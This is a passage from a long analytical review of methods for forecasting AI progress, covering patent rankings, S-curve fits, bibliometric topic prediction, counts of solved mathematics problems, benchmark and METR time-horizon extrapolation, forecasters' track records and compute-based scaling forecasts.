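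| Semi-supervised learning | 0.65 | Robotics | 0.59 |
| Neural networks and deep learning | Below average | Brain-computer interfaces | 0.10 |

Rule-based machine learning ranked first among techniques. Its programs learn many local rules, each covering part of the data, instead of fitting one model to all of it. A k of 0.92 means performance multiplies by 2.5 every year. Neural networks and deep learning (which uses networks with many layers) were below the average for techniques.

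This ranking was wrong about deep learning, the technique that mattered most. The leading AI models of 2026 are all deep neural networks, while rule-based machine learning remains a small speciality. Multi-task learning's second place counts in the ranking's favour, because its patents overlap heavily with those on deep learning and today's language models handle a wide variety of tasks. But transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task for another) and reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error) had average or low rates, even though they also overlap heavily with deep learning and developers rely on them to build current models.

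The ranking of applications did much better. Natural language generation (programs that write text) came first with a k of 1.96, or about sevenfold a year, and dialogue came third. ChatGPT made both famous in November 2022, more than two years after the patent data end. The lower rate for robotics also looks reasonable, since robots have improved more slowly than chatbots.

However, patent data wasn't needed to pick text generation. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been writing convincing text for two years when the team submitted the paper in September 2022. The published version also cites a "recent flurry of activity" in generative AI as validation, although it argues that activity is a poor measure of progress.

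Nobody can check the estimated rates, because the forecast doesn't specify a measure of improvement. At sevenfold a year, text generation would have become more than 100,000 times better between 2020 and 2026. Rezazadegan and colleagues list accuracy, speed, energy use and several other qualities that a good measure would have to combine, and acknowledge that no such measure exists. Some of these qualities, including accuracy, can't grow that much. Sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, has an estimated rate of about threefold a year, but a program that is right 90% of the time can't become three times as accurate. The four highest rates also lie outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula.

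The method might work better for applications than for techniques, for two reasons. First, the MIT group designed it for technologies that do one job, such as writing text. Rule-based machine learning is a body of knowledge that people use for many jobs, so it isn't clear what its improvement rate would measure. Second, an application can benefit from whichever technique works best, so a forecaster could be right about text generation without knowing whether rules or neural networks would work better.

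Averaging probably lowered deep learning's score too. Deep learning had many more patents than rule-based machine learning, but a smaller share of them were highly central. Suppose a popular technique has 100 patents with a centrality of 0.9 and 900 routine ones at 0.5. Its average is 0.54, which gives a k of about 0.20. An obscure technique with 20 patents at 0.9 and 20 at 0.5 has an average of 0.70 and a k of 0.54, even though it has only a fifth as many central patents. A technique may therefore score badly because many companies have found routine uses for it.

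Patents also miss much of the work on techniques. Nobody patented backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, and both American and European rules restrict patents on abstract inventions. Companies give away other tools, such as Meta's Llama language models. A product that applies an algorithm is usually easier to patent than the algorithm. Still, the method's success with applications could partly be luck, because it rests mainly on text generation and dialogue, which are closely related.

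Rezazadegan and colleagues attributed deep learning's low improvement rate partly to the amount of computation it needs. They cited an estimate that doubling a model's performance takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much computation in practice, and concluded that progress could hit a bottleneck. They put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million and argued that extra spending does not speed up a technology with a low improvement rate. Deep learning looks like a strong counterexample, because companies have since spent far more than $4.6 million on single models and the models have kept getting better. Patents on neural networks contain no information about this spending, such as how many chips a company will buy to run them. A bottleneck could still appear if spending stops growing.

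### Language-processing patents and the fax machine

Garechana, Río-Belver and colleagues (2018), in *Using take-off phase data for forecasting the evolution of emergent technologies*, used S-curves to forecast patents on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and on four other young technologies. Early counts leave an S-curve's ceiling almost undetermined, so they borrowed the shape of the curve from an older technology:

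1. Measure how fast patents grew during the take-off of six mature technologies, including photocopiers, photographic film and fax machines.
2. Pair each young technology with a mature one that grew at a similar rate during take-off.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the mature technology's patents.
4. Keep the shape of that curve, and choose the ceiling that makes it pass through the young technology's patent count for 2016.

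Language processing matched the fax machine. Language processing patents were forecast to reach maturity in 2046, when yearly growth would fall below 1%, with a total of 37,106.

The date comes almost entirely from the fax machine's patent curve. Once the shape of the curve is fixed, changing the ceiling has no effect on when growth slows. Drones, which the team also paired with the fax machine, got the same date of 2046. The ceiling depends on a single count, so if a broader search had found twice as many language patents in 2016, the forecast total would have been about 74,000. For virtual reality, the method forecast 399,189 patents, which Garechana and colleagues call "irrational" and blame on a spike in early fax patents. Newer products have also replaced most of the six mature technologies, so their curves partly reflect obsolescence.

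The forecast total of 37,106 already looks too low. The World Intellectual Property Organization's 2019 survey of AI patents, whose categories Rezazadegan and colleagues adapted, counted nearly 340,000 AI inventions. About 14% of them, or roughly 48,000, involved language processing, and the same search would find more today. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey probably used a broader search than Garechana and colleagues did. But if a different search can already produce a higher count than the one forecast after 30 years of growth, the forecast total is not much use.

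The patent data also end in 2016, one year before researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even a correct patent count would not have shown when computers would be able to hold a fluent conversation, which happened more than 20 years before the forecast date of maturity.

### Which topics AI researchers will study next

Other teams have forecast what AI researchers will work on. Krenn and colleagues extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers published between 1992 and 2020. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the same title or abstract. They then compared ten methods for predicting which unlinked pairs would become linked within one, three or five years. Several of the methods came from a public competition.

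The best forecasts had an AUC of up to 0.93, where random guessing would give 0.5. For pairs of concepts that later appeared together in at least three papers, the AUC was above 0.995. Krenn and colleagues checked for leakage and duplicated data but could not explain why this part of AI research was so predictable. Simple measures of the network, with no machine learning, were competitive, so much of the success may come from popular concepts continuing to be paired with new ones.

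Only about 1 to 3% of the pairs became linked, so false alarms are common, as with DELPHI. A method with an AUC of 0.93 might catch 85% of the future links and wrongly flag 15% of the other pairs. If 2% of pairs become linked, only about one flag in ten would be right. This may be good enough for a researcher looking for ideas, but a funder would need a more selective method.

In the same network, the concept with the most links was "decision tree" in 1994, "machine learning" in 1996, "logic program" in 2000, "neural network" in 2005, "experimental result" in 2011, "machine learning" again in 2013 and "neural network" again in 2015. An analyst who chose the leading concept in 2015 would have picked the right technique, which patent centrality did not identify even with five more years of data. But the same rule would have led the analyst to logic programming in 2000.

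A follow-up, *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024), tried to predict which new pairs of concepts would have a high impact, measured by citations rather than by whether an idea makes AI systems more capable. It reached an AUC of 0.948 on data for 2019.

Other forecasters group papers into clusters and predict which clusters will grow. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, used citations to divide tens of millions of papers from all fields into about 100,000 clusters. They counted a cluster's growth as exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by at least 8% a year, measured from its previous peak to three years after the forecast. For a score, they borrowed the critical success index from weather forecasting:

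CSI = correct alarms / (correct alarms + false alarms + misses).

Suppose 100 storms occur and a forecaster issues 150 warnings, of which 50 are correct and 100 are false alarms. The forecaster also misses 50 storms, so the critical success index (CSI) is 50 / (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. Klavans and colleagues describe this as roughly the state of the art for predicting major storms three days ahead, and they adopted it as their pass mark. Their method reached it in six of nine broad fields and in 10 of 11 computing disciplines. But they had assigned some papers to clusters using later citations, which is a form of leakage. They thought the effect on the scores was modest but had not measured it.

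The method did much worse in regular use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Murdick worked, built a related four-parameter model into a public tool called the Map of Science. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later checked the forecasts, and its *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10% of the clusters flagged for extreme growth went on to achieve it. Just under 9% of all clusters did so in the historical data that ETO used for a replacement model, so the flags were hardly better than random choice. The CSI cannot exceed the share of flags that are correct, so it was at most about 10%, far below the pass mark.

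It is hard to tell how much of the drop leakage caused, because CSET's clusters and model differed from the originals and the pandemic disrupted publishing during part of the period. But this is one of the few cases of an organisation checking its own bibliometric forecasts after using them, and the result is a reason to be cautious about high scores from hindcasts.

ETO's replacement is a neural network with 141 inputs, including a cluster's age, its past growth and the number of countries involved. ETO reports large gains in accuracy, but it tested the network on held-out clusters from the same years as the training data. As with the neural network in the arXiv hindcast, the training data therefore included what happened to other clusters during the period being forecast. A better test will be possible after 2028, when the current forecasts mature. One flagged cluster, on AI models that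 control robots using images and language, was already in the top 1% for recent growth, so a simple rule that extended recent trends would probably have picked it too.

### Secrecy, delays and papers written with AI

All of these methods depend on papers and patents continuing to record research in roughly the same way. A change in how companies patented corn around 2008 was enough to make estimates of corn yield growth unreliable. The way AI research is recorded is now changing much faster.

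Leading laboratories publish less than they used to about how their best systems work. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training compute. In October 2026 the company published 372 mathematical results in one day. The results came from an unreleased internal model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Only ten came with the prompts that produced them (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). An analyst counting documents would have seen a surge in mathematics but little sign of the AI advance that caused it.

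Patents have a different problem because they appear late. Rezazadegan and colleagues cite the argument that patents are a less useful guide when a field's innovation cycle is shorter than the patenting process. Their own study shows how serious this delay can be. Its data end in September 2020, and by the time it was published in April 2024, ChatGPT had turned language models from a research tool into a product with a hundred million users.

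Papers appear faster than patents, but AI now helps to write them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for the 2027 meeting. In November 2026 STOC listed 1,665, even though the committee had limited each author to five. The committee attributes the growth to AI tools, which it says make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem or the field.

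Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR grew even faster, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. If they had doubled every 23 months, as monthly AI papers on arXiv once did, ICLR would have received about 25,000 for 2027.

Some of this growth reflects real progress. A correct proof is a contribution whether or not its author understands it, and more papers may mean that researchers are solving more problems. But the STOC committee also expected many more mediocre papers, and a count doesn't distinguish them from real contributions. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's mathematical results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. When a paper costs that little, the number of papers depends largely on how many someone chooses to produce. Citation-based methods have the same problem, because AI-written papers also cite other papers.

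The response to these papers distorts the counts further. STOC now requires authors to post every submission to arXiv before the deadline, which would raise the arXiv count for theoretical computer science even if nobody wrote more papers. S-curve forecasts of arXiv counts already had enormous errors before this.

### Counting solved problems

Another way to measure progress is to count results instead of documents. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and records when each was solved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem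 in mathematics.

The tally uses papers only to rank problems by importance. A flood of mediocre papers might change the ranking slightly, but it would not change which problems have been solved. The ranking must use only mentions from before a problem was solved, because a famous solution leads to more papers about the problem.

Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, only about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which can be easier to find than a proof of a general statement. Counterexamples made up a quarter of the human results over the past decade and 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release.

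*Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), a blog post about the tally by Techno | Phil | oSoph, reports that 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved that year, 88 by AI systems or people working with them and seven by people working alone. It describes the previous six months as equivalent to 25 years of ordinary research. This figure extends the earlier rate in a straight line, so it treats all the problems as equal and assumes that mathematicians would have continued at the same pace.

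A tally of solved problems also leaves out the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 (about 9%). The model solved 63% of those completely and special cases of another 27%. The tally can therefore rise because the model improves or because the company tries more problems. A success rate on a fixed set of problems would distinguish between these causes.

The tally is also much better at recording progress than at predicting it. Before 2026, no more than four of the top 100 problems had been solved in any year, so someone extending the trend would have expected a handful of solutions at most. AI was already improving quickly at mathematics, and in mid-2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. But a list of famous unsolved problems can't show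 improvement until a system is good enough to solve one.

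## Forecasts of AI capability from benchmark scores

Benchmarks usually include easier tasks than famous unsolved problems, so their scores start to rise much earlier than a tally of solved problems does. To make a forecast, an analyst fits a trend to the best score at each date and extends it to estimate either the score on a future date or when the trend will reach a chosen score. Forecasters extend the cost of solar panels in much the same way, but a percentage score can't rise above 100%, whereas a price can keep halving.

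### Extending a score that stops at 100%

One way around the cap is to extend the log-odds of the score,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of tasks solved. The log-odds are −2.2 at 10%, 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and they can keep rising without the score ever reaching 100%. When they rise steadily, the score follows an S-curve. Early counts of papers can't fix the ceiling of an S-curve, but here the forecaster roughly knows it. Faulty questions can put it slightly below 100%.

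FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, shows how much still depends on the analyst's choices. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score as 2% in late 2024, 24% a few weeks later, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. An analyst who extended the 2025 trend by nine months would have got one of these forecasts for September 2026:

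| Starting score for the trend | Extending the score itself | Extending the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% |

Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score reached 94% that month. The log-odds forecast with the earlier starting point came close, but an analyst at the end of 2025 would have had no strong reason to choose that starting point over the other.

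Scores near either end of the scale contain little information. On a test of 300 problems, 2% is six correct answers, so two or three lucky ones could change the trend a lot. Near 100%, a much better model can gain only a point or two. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. A single benchmark therefore rarely lasts long enough to support a forecast of more than a year or two.

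### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the cap by measuring how long a task takes a person. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has three main steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
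2. An AI system attempts each task six times. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the system's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the AI works, which is usually much less time than a person would need.

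A time horizon has no built-in ceiling, so a forecaster can extrapolate it in the same way as a cost trend. METR chose an exponential curve over an S-curve because it had seen no slowdown, and because small differences in early data can greatly change the ceiling an S-curve predicts. The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and growth may have been faster in 2024.

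Later models provide a test of these trends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in use nineteen months later, can finish tasks that take a person roughly 40 hours, or about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Assumed doubling time | Forecast horizon for September 2026 |
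|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.6 hours |
| 4 months | 27 hours |
| 3 months | 81 hours |

Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a time horizon six times too short, while the faster trend from 2024 came much closer. Horizons grew from one hour to 40 in 19 months, doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Faisal also reports this doubling time. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but this had not happened by November 2026. If the current pace continues, horizons will reach a working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2027. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), METR's original trend reached that point between 2027 and 2031.

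The 40-hour figure is much less certain than it looks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this version added much longer tasks, again with estimated human times.

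In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would move a forecast date by a tolerable four months or so. A bias that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the doubling time. That could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

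The estimates are also too imprecise to rank models released close together. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* states that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. A forecaster can use the trend over several years, but shouldn't infer much from one new data point.

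Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Even so, progress sped up after models passed the half-hour mark. On METR's newer scale, horizons doubled about every six months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, mostly in the easy range, and about every 3.6 months after that. If Fithian is right, the underlying improvement has accelerated more than the horizons show.

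### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Another way to outlast saturation is to connect old benchmarks to new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, using the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The slope α is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If α = 2, a model with capability 2 would score 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 3.

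A computer program chooses the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but the models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks. If an old model and a new one each share some benchmarks with a third, the program can place all three on the same scale. The scale is arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

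The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit does not use dates, so it does not assume this steady rise. However, the steadiness depends on the shape of the curve that links capability to scores, because a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale.

Ho and colleagues also found that capability predicts METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85). In minutes,

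time horizon ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58).

Gaining 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which means it doubles every four months. The paper's main text gives five months, but the calculation in a footnote gives four. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the trend gives a horizon of 27 hours for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was roughly 40 hours, only two or three months ahead of the trend, so the forecast did well over its first year.

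Their longer forecast puts capability at about 4.4 by October 2028, which they convert into a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30). These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, which a reader could easily mistake for working weeks. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or nearly a year of 40-hour weeks.

The trend may already have steepened. Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, the 1.65 units that Ho and colleagues expected over three years would take a year and a half.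 The finding covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

A single capability score also hides differences in what models do well. Claude models do better than their score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Ho and colleagues warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them. The hardest tier of FrontierMath was among the most difficult benchmarks on their scale, and models saturated it within a year.

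### How thin the evidence is

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the public data, because Costa concluded that the data couldn't support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. The audit covers 62 AI systems released up to August 2026, of which 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and 27 are closed.

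Only seven of the 62 systems in the sample have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Anyone converting a forecast of computing power into a time horizon must therefore estimate the conversion from those seven. None of the closed systems from 2026 has a compute estimate, so the conversion comes from older models and the forecaster has to assume that it still holds for newer ones. The error range from fitting a line through the seven points doesn't include the risk that this assumption is wrong.

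The overlap would be somewhat larger if Costa had counted older measurements. None of the open-weight systems in the sample has a horizon, but according to its page, METR measured several in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. However, those measurements used the first version of METR's scale, and the two versions don't match.

Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, so a system one doubling ahead of another on the old version is 1.21 doublings ahead on the new one. By METR's own figures, the update widened the gap by lowering one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%, although the models had not changed. These revisions shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

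A target two years away at the old rate of growth would be about 20 months away with a slope of 1.21. The 95% interval on the slope, 1.02 to 1.39, gives a range of 17 to 23.5 months. Mixing the versions is a larger risk, because if old models keep their scores from the old version while new models are scored on the new one, some of the apparent progress comes from the change of scale.

The problem is worse when one benchmark replaces another. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 using log-odds, 1.31 using plain percentages and 1.98 using logarithms of the scores. A forecaster could roughly double the apparent pace of progress by choosing a different scale. Reliably detecting a 10% mismatch between two versions would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both, far more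 than anyone has.

Costa reports that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record (73%) came from METR. These 52 results share the same tasks and human timings, so an error in either affects all of them and remains after averaging. If the errors were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of about seven. But if every human time were 30% too long, every horizon would also be 30% too long. A forecast based on these results can therefore be wrong despite having a narrow error range.

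The 73% applies only to Costa's sample. Costa chose the systems partly to compare compute with capability, and METR has one of the few long-running measures of capability. Still, people who forecast from time horizons rely on the same source, and independent measurements on different tasks would probably help them more than better curve-fitting.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran one of the first scored contests on AI benchmarks. Paid forecasters predicted what the best scores would be in June 2022 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their median forecast for MMLU was 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. For MATH, they forecast 12.7%, but the score reached 50.3%, a level they hadn't expected until 2025. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, so, measured in log-odds, it rose about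 four times as much as forecast. However, the forecasters overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

The Forecasting Research Institute got a similar result over a longer period. In 2022 it asked 169 people, a mix of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions), to predict events related to global risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and a question about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' general skill evidently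 didn't carry over to a field changing this fast.

Todd's scoring in October 2026 covered the next 18 months. It included forecasts that Todd and others had made for an expert panel run by the same institute, and some from elsewhere.

| Question | Most forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Below 32% | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Well below 23% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
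| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers thought extreme, was also among the more accurate forecasts. Events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace.

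The largest error was in predicting when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. In December 2024, the median guess of more than 1,000 AI researchers was around 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because of an expected gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to find new ideas.

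Todd blames the low benchmark forecasts on two other mistakes. One was averaging the slower trend from before 2024 with the faster trend since then, when only the faster one continued. The other was thinking in percentage points. Measured in log-odds, going from 2% to 4% on FrontierMath is a gain of 0.7, about as large as the 0.8 gain from 10% to 20%, while going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.2.

These results are strong evidence that most forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in this period, but they are less independent than they look. A general speed-up would make forecasts of mathematics, programming and time horizons fail together, much as policy changes affected all six energy technologies in the comparison with experts. A slowdown could just as easily make all the forecasters look too optimistic. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss.

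The 421 people whose survey answers Epoch AI's post scores did much better in 2025. Most were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Before 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
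| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

These one-year forecasts should be more accurate than the three-year forecasts in the institute's tournament, so comparing the two isn't fair. The errors are also larger than they look in percentage points. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88% and the result was 80.9%, but starting from o3's 71.7%, the log-odds rose only half as much as forecast. On Cybench they rose almost twice as much as forecast, so the errors went in both directions. Epoch AI thinks one reason for the Cybench error was that some people judged how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending its trend.

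The same forecasters did worse on questions other than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. So a good record of forecasting benchmark scores doesn't show that someone can predict AI companies' revenue or how the public will react.

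None of these exercises compared the forecasters with a fixed baseline, such as continuing each benchmark's recent rise in log-odds. The result would depend on the starting date, as it does for FrontierMath, so the organisers would have to choose the rule before the year began.

### Whether higher scores mean more useful work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

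This is about as fast as progress on FrontierMath, whose best score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. Progress on paid projects therefore seems to have trailed progress on the mathematics benchmark by about a year, which is evidence against the view that AI was only getting better at tests. Forecasters should be careful about extending the trend, however, because one model, Fable 5.2, is far ahead. Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. Repeating Fable 5.2's gain in log-odds would give a score of about 95%, but repeating the gain from 2.5% to 21% would give only 73%.

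GPT-6 Astra's 21% is also lower than its time horizon would suggest. The freelancers needed a median of 11.5 hours per project, so a system with a 40-hour horizon ought to succeed on well over half of them. But METR's tasks are mostly software, while the index includes a lot of visual work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, and concluded that horizons grow exponentially there too, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A date based on the software horizon may therefore be years wrong for another occupation, even if the growth rate is right.

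Even in software, a model can pass a test without doing the job well. SWE-bench counts a code change as correct if it passes automated tests, but *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that software maintainers reject about half of the changes that pass, often for poor quality or ignoring the project's conventions. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers by 19%, although models' benchmark scores were already rising quickly. That result is too old to describe current models, but it shows that scores and productivity can move in opposite directions.

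The gap is largest when success is hard to check. For their November update, Kinniment's team at METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best when a program can check the answer, so benchmarks tend to measure the abilities that training improves fastest.

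Using figures from its own research, OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The improvement from March to October was fast, but the log-odds of success rose only a little over half as fast as on the Remote Labor Index.

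Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company figures like these with time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap comes from differences in the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas company research depends on unwritten knowledge and existing code, and staff may give AI work they already expect to be difficult. Whatever causes the gap, forecasting when AI will do company research requires the horizon for that kind of work.

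A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months the benchmark would be a year and a half ahead of the work. Naam finds that this gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the inferred one between June and October 2026. A growing gap is harder to correct for than a constant one. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, but if the difference in growth rates persists, the delay between a benchmark result and comparable work inside a company will keep growing.

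## Forecasts of AI capability from computing power

A forecaster can estimate how much computing power AI developers will have, then infer what their models will be able to do. Companies plan data centres years ahead, so this kind of forecast can extend further than one that extrapolates past results on a benchmark that saturates within a year or two. But it takes several steps to infer which tasks models will complete from the data centres companies plan to build, and each step adds error.

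### From money to tasks

Training compute is the product of three quantities:

training compute = spending on chips × chip speed per dollar × length of the training run.

If each year a company spends twice as much, gets 1.4 times the computing speed per dollar, and runs training for 1.25 times as long, its training compute grows 3.5-fold a year.

Scaling laws then link compute to prediction error, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. A common form is

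error = E + a × C^(−b),

where C is training compute and E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the rest of the error by only 11%. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that relationships like this have held while models grew about a millionfold. But they are observed regularities, so they could break down in larger models.

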